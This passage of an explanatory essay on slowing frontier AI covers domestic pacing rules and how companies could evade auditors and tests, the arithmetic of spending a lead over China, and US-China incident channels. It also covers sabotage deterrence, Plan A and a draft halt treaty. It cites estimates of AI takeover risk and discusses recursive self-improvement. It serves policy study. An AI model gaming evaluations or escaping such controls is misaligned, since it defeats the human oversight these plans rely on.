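| Cap on assessed risk | Press assessors for low estimates | Use several independent assessors |
| Waiting period | Describe capability research as safety work, or improve a model in many small steps | Let evaluators see what the AI is doing; count small gains together |
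| Ceiling on perplexity | Choose a convenient test, or add ability after pre-training | Use one secret test for everyone; limit later training too |

Almost all of these remedies depend on people inside the companies who can see what the chips and models are doing. Such access is easier to arrange within one country than between rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and ordinary legal penalties would be enough to enforce domestic rules, without the special hardware that an international agreement might need. Companies can still mislead auditors, but a company takes a much greater risk by hiding a project from American authorities than a government does by hiding one from a foreign inspector.

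### Spending a lead

None of these limits binds a Chinese company. A country that slows down alone therefore uses up some of its lead, and simple arithmetic shows how much time it can buy. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and drops to a fraction *s* of its former speed, while its rival continues as before. The rival draws level after

*L*/(1 − *s*) months.

A gentler slowdown can last longer before a rival catches up, but it doesn't delay the leader's AI any more than a halt would. A leader that is six months ahead could halt completely for six months or work at half speed for 12. At half speed, it would still make six months' worth of progress in that time, so either choice would delay its AI by six months.

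The real allowance may be larger, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. For this reason, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. The allowance would grow further if China also slowed down out of concern for safety. The United States could also speed up if it noticed in time that China was about to overtake it. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to devote more effort to Chinese AI companies. It also wants tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead.

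A government that can delay AI development by about a year in total must decide when to use that delay. The AI Futures Project would save most of it for late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can do the most useful safety research. A constant limit on research compute instead produces most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. But waiting is risky because the government may change its mind or fail to agree that the moment has come. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends moderate trials now, such as reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety research, and aggressive pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

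Security affects how much a leading company can slow down without losing its lead. If China can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead mainly produces a better model for China to steal. A company that slows its research while it improves its security could even end up with a larger lead. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

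Slowing down also has drawbacks. A country that uses up its lead has no margin left if it has misjudged its rival, and estimates of China's lag already range from four to nine months. Patients may wait longer for treatments that stronger AI would have found, though wider use of existing models could make up for part of that. Chips also accumulate during a slowdown. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, which discusses a possible pacing charter for AI companies, lists as an open question whether this stockpile would cause a dangerous jump in capability once the limits ended. Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers would keep the chips busy, but a company could quickly switch them back to research.

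Anthropic's six-week delay reduces its own lead over OpenAI and Google but not the American lead over China, because the other two companies can continue. A law that bound all American companies would reduce the country's lead over China and leave the companies' positions relative to one another largely unchanged.

### Is it too little?

Supporters of a halt think all this misses the scale of the danger. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have had the driver slow only to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement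 from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total at most 12 to 18 months.

Amodei called the 14 days a small first step, and other parts of his proposed law are much stricter. If safety work stalled, his capability thresholds would block further training, which would amount to a halt at the frontier. The AI Futures Project's plan begins with a pause that the government could impose with little preparation. Domestic limits can therefore be strict, but strict limits depend on evaluators who recognize the danger and a government willing to act on their advice while China keeps developing AI.

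Häggström's objection is harder to answer if making AI safe takes much longer than the lead allows. Even in the AI Futures Project's example of a well-run risk cap, the chance of an AI takeover falls only from 75% to around 40%. The project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, whereas an agreement with China could gain years and potentially decades.

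## Restraint between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has promised to slow down. Several options lie between these talks and a worldwide halt. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding:

| Option | What it limits | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | Nothing directly | Staff and a shared definition of a serious incident | One side hides an incident or doesn't answer |
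| Common rules on use and testing | Some dangerous uses of AI | Similar standards in both countries | The rules are too vague to check |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival's attempt to gain a decisive advantage | Good intelligence and the means to disable data centres | A project goes unnoticed, or an attack starts a war |
| Pacing deal backed by trade pressure | The speed of development | Leverage over China, and monitoring | China refuses or retaliates |
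| Plan A | Speed at first, then capability for five years | A deal by 2029 and trusted verification | A secret project or a much better algorithm |
| Draft halt treaty | Large training runs and research that raises capability | Almost every country, and intrusive inspections | Governments never sign, or the ban comes too late |

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They had no plans to slow development. Al Jazeera's *Trump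 hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rebuffed American technology companies' calls for a slowdown.

Such a channel might be used for incidents like one in the spring of 2026, when an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, retells this story from a CNN report published two days before the September trade talks. Wang suggests that it prompted the agreement on AI, but neither government has said so.

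The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. According to Wang, they disagree about who would judge whether an event seriously threatens national security, and China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle which events countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

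It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which would also cover methods of testing advanced models. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but five days later a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next round as due in November.

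Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews (2026) reported. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. But according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he also called for cooperation with China on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The account describes no specific safety mechanism.

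The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on one rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than an understanding of November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's published version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and quotes only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

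### Safer or slower

All of these measures are meant to make the race safer without slowing it. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar agreements during the Cold War. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent collisions between their warships. Both agreements probably reduced the risk of accidental war, but neither limited the number of weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew for more than two decades after 1963.

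A channel helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis begins. This is probably right, since officials who already know each other are more likely to believe a warning.

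Requiring a human in military decisions is sensible but may not achieve much. People were involved throughout the cargo ship incident and still nearly acted on the false report. An officer who has seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation satisfies the rule without exercising much judgement. Neither country could easily check how the other's officers make these decisions.

Safety measures can also strengthen the incentive to race. In the simple race-or-halt game, risks of 50% and 60% produce a stag hunt, which can end in a mutual halt worth 60 to each developer. If shared safety work cut the risks to 10% and 20%, racing would become the better choice whatever the rival did. Each developer could then expect 48, up from 24 in the more dangerous race, but would lose the chance of getting 60. Governments therefore can't count on safety cooperation to lead to a slowdown, though this isn't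 a good reason to keep AI dangerous.

The effect of joint testing depends on what the tests find. Reassuring results would encourage racing, while alarming ones would make an agreement easier.

### Slowing a rival by threatening sabotage

A country can also try to restrain its rival without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that great powers already deter each other from using AI to seek dominance. If one came close, a rival could sabotage its project. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

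The rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its training runs. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

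Deterrence of this kind depends on the chance that sabotage will work. Suppose restraint is worth 60 to a country, a successful project 100, and a sabotaged project 20. The country will hold back only if its rival has at least a 50% chance of stopping the project. If the rival would notice the project 60% of the time and could then disable it 70% of the time, its chance of stopping the project is 42%. Attempting the project is then worth about 66, more than restraint, so the threat fails. If the rival could disable 90% of the projects it noticed, its chance would rise to 54% and the threat would work.

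Detection may be the weakest part of the plan. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a breakthrough or misread the evidence. A government afraid of acting too late might also attack a harmless project.

Governments would also have to decide what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI, who worked on the draft halt treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that recursive self-improvement is a poor red line because it has no obvious starting point and, once it is under way, a rival may have too little time to act. Events in 2026 support him, since American companies already use AI for much of their AI research and people disagree about whether self-improvement has begun.

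Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, but a country that relies on sabotage has to attack first, in response to something its rival has built but not used. The rival might retaliate, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), replying that red lines needn't be exact because nuclear deterrence has always involved some uncertainty about what would provoke an attack. That answers the objection about red lines better than the one about detection. A country can hold back even when it is unsure how its rival will respond, but it has little reason to if it expects its rival not to notice.

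Some of the security measures that protect American models from theft also weaken the deterrent, because they make a project harder to spy on and sabotage.

### Bargaining with the country in second place

A negotiated slowdown avoids the risks of sabotage, but China has to want it. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in 2025 that a truce becomes more attractive as China catches up. They now think China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions, which they call throttling, to get a mutual deal.

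The earlier payoffs show how such a threat would work. When the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race, racing was worth about 67 to it and 29 to China. Suppose a slowdown that preserved the American lead was worth 95 to the United States and 25 to China. China would refuse, even though the two countries together would gain. The United States could threaten trade restrictions that would lower China's payoff from racing by 10. Racing would then be worth 19 to China, so it should accept the slowdown. The United States could also offer a more equal deal, worth 88 to itself and 32 to China.

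The threat looks better for the United States, which keeps 95 instead of 88. But trade restrictions would hurt American companies too, and China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Trump threatened 100% tariffs, and within weeks the two sides agreed to suspend most of these measures. China therefore has reason to doubt that the United States would keep up severe restrictions for long.

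A threat also has to stay in force after China signs. If China found other customers and suppliers, it would prefer racing to the deal and might leave. China would also need confidence that the United States would lift the restrictions as promised, because a country that expects punishment either way gains nothing by cooperating.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a country can accept an inferior position if it gets something in return. Japan agreed to three tons of battleships and battlecruisers for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. In exchange, those two countries agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer close to home. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after limiting those fleets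 for about 14 years.

A pacing deal could also avoid keeping China in second place by setting the same limit on capability for both countries. The United States would stop at that limit, while China would continue until it caught up. The United States would lose its lead, which many American officials would find as unacceptable as China finds permanent inferiority.

### Do chip controls help or hurt?

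American controls on AI chips are the most obvious thing to trade for Chinese restraint, but the two governments have kept them out of the talks. Wang Zhiyuan writes that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled them out as a subject in September. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

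Critics argue that the controls intensify the race by giving Chinese companies a reason to design their own chips and by supporting Beijing's belief that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. If so, threatening to stop those sales would give the United States little leverage.

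But China created a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and was already spending heavily on the industry before the broad American export controls of October 2022. The controls probably made this effort more urgent without causing it. They have also worked to some extent. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

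The chip controls lengthen the time available to respond to a breakout from an agreement, but they also make China less willing to sign one. Offering chips in return for restraint would make breakout easier. Ordinary trade concessions avoid this problem because they don't give China more AI chips. The two governments have proposed that each cut tariffs on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports from the other, and the United States could enlarge its offer.

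### Plan A: continue, then pause

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about how the United States and China might restrain AI together. The story is a recommendation, though its authors consider it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the two governments make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. AI keeps improving under the deal until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. The countries then begin a verified pause and resume development in 2040.

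The deal allows computing power to grow but deliberately slows the improvement of algorithms, so most progress comes from more chips and should be easier to predict. Research must be public. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, opposed banning researchers from sharing discoveries because a ban would make it harder for outsiders to assess the risks of AI and the evidence that it is safe.

Waiting until 2035 to pause would let patients and companies benefit from much better AI in the meantime, and would give safety researchers expert-level AI to help them. It would also give engineers time to develop reliable equipment for monitoring chips, which Ansari expects to take until at least 2032.

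The drawback is that AI at the level of top experts could do AI research. A country that broke the pause could immediately put very large numbers of these AIs to work on research, using six more years' worth of chips, so there might be much less time to respond in 2035 than today. Plan A also depends heavily on its dates. Trump's successor, who takes office in January 2029, would probably have to make the deal, and it would come too late if superintelligence arrived before then.

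### The draft treaty: stop first

Scher and colleagues would halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, instead of letting it reach expert level first. Their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, would limit training runs and unmonitored chips and restrict research, including research that would make violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which other countries with particular influence over AI could join later. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly as technology changed. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but each power could also rely on its own intelligence. Other countries that joined the coalition would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Those that refused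 to join could face sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, members could enforce the treaty's rules by sabotaging a dangerous project.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of racing towards superintelligence. They also accept that governments don't currently have the political will to sign such a treaty, so they include a version that countries could introduce in stages.

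They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. This problem has grown more serious in the year since. If existing models can already do much of the work of AI research, the treaty would have to control how people use them as well as ban new ones, and use is harder to check than a large training run.

### How the limits would end

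The two plans differ most in how long they would last and what would have to happen before development resumed:

| | Plan A | Draft halt treaty |
|---|---|---|
| When capability stops rising | 2035, at the level of top human experts | Soon after the treaty takes effect |
| How long the stop lasts | About five years | As long as necessary, perhaps decades |
| Compute | Keeps growing | Strict limits on training, with chips in monitored facilities |
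| Algorithms | Slower progress, with open research | Bans on research that raises capability |
| What ends the stop | The two governments restart in 2040 | Evidence that people can develop superintelligence safely |

The year 2040 comes from a story, but real governments would need a rule for deciding when to resume. Finke looked at eight sets of international agreements, including nuclear treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending it completely once it had achieved its purpose. Most only explain how a country can leave. Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have little precedent to follow.

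Finke judges possible conditions for ending the agreement by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies could also spend the agreement's last months preparing to race as soon as it ended. A condition based on progress in safety would be more accurate, but the parties might disagree about whether researchers had met it.

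Some conditions for lifting limits on AI development are easy to manipulate. If countries agreed to resume after several years without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause one. A period without incidents would also be weak evidence that resuming is safe, since existing models might behave well even if much stronger ones would not.

Finke, Scher and colleagues' conditions include a scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Of these, the consensus comes closest to measuring the danger they fear most. But governments would have to choose whose opinion counted, and a country falling behind economically might dispute the experts' judgement.

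As a compromise, Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit training compute. During that time, a new organization would work out what safety progress should be enough to relax the limit. The countries would then have to accept its conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

A government might sign this arrangement because it wouldn't be giving up AI indefinitely. But extending the limits requires agreement, so a country that wanted to resume development could probably end them by refusing. Under the draft halt treaty, development stays frozen until the evidence is good enough. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone should prefer the treaty's rule, while someone who worries more about losing the benefits of AI, or about a permanent world authority, should prefer Finke's.

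Finke assumes that countries would keep such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Some researchers have proposed a stronger method, in which each country holds a digital key that the other's AI data centres need to operate. Either could then halt the other's development by withholding its key. This would greatly reduce the advantage of breaking the agreement, as long as neither country had secret data centres. It would also let a hostile government shut down much of its rival's economy, so the two countries would need either more trust than they have now or a system in which the keys affected only frontier training.

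### Objections to the two plans

A reader commenting on the announcement of Plan A argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers found an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on ordinary computers. He wanted governments to punish researchers who shared new methods, and ideally to close the AI companies. He cited American restrictions on publishing details of military radar as evidence that governments can control technical knowledge for decades.

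The authors answered that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. They were open to stricter rules with government support, but thought secrecy would do harm as well as good. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, controlling chips also slows most research on algorithms. The remaining 10% could still lead to disaster if it included one very large breakthrough.

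Any well-equipped group might use a dangerous algorithm if everyone could read about it. But if only American and Chinese inspectors knew about it, both governments could run it secretly, as a third participant in the discussion pointed out. Inspections of large data centres would then no longer be enough to sustain the deal. It would last only if both governments feared superintelligence so much that neither would build it even if it thought the other might.

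Other critics wanted to gain more time. A participant from Lightcone, an organization whose staff worked on the scenario, preferred either a halt of more than 25 years or a version that restricts compute heavily and lets algorithms improve. He estimated that the second option could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would avoid a growing stock of chips, which makes a breakout faster, but progress would come from better algorithms, which are the hardest source of progress for inspectors to see.

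The AI Futures Project also describes a longer halt, Plan S, and concedes that it might be better than Plan A. One of its doubts about Plan S is how people would use the extra decades. One reader suggested raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo replied that most people were very unlikely to adopt such technology within 60 years, and that a small group of enhanced researchers might build superintelligence faster.

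A more immediate objection to the draft halt treaty is that Washington and Beijing aren't negotiating anything like it. Scher and colleagues answer that a treaty takes time to design, and governments may want one suddenly after an alarming event. But a ready draft achieves little if the other side won't accept it, as with the Baruch Plan. China would be more likely to agree if its own scientists and officials had helped write the draft, and the two governments could start that work in their AI dialogue.
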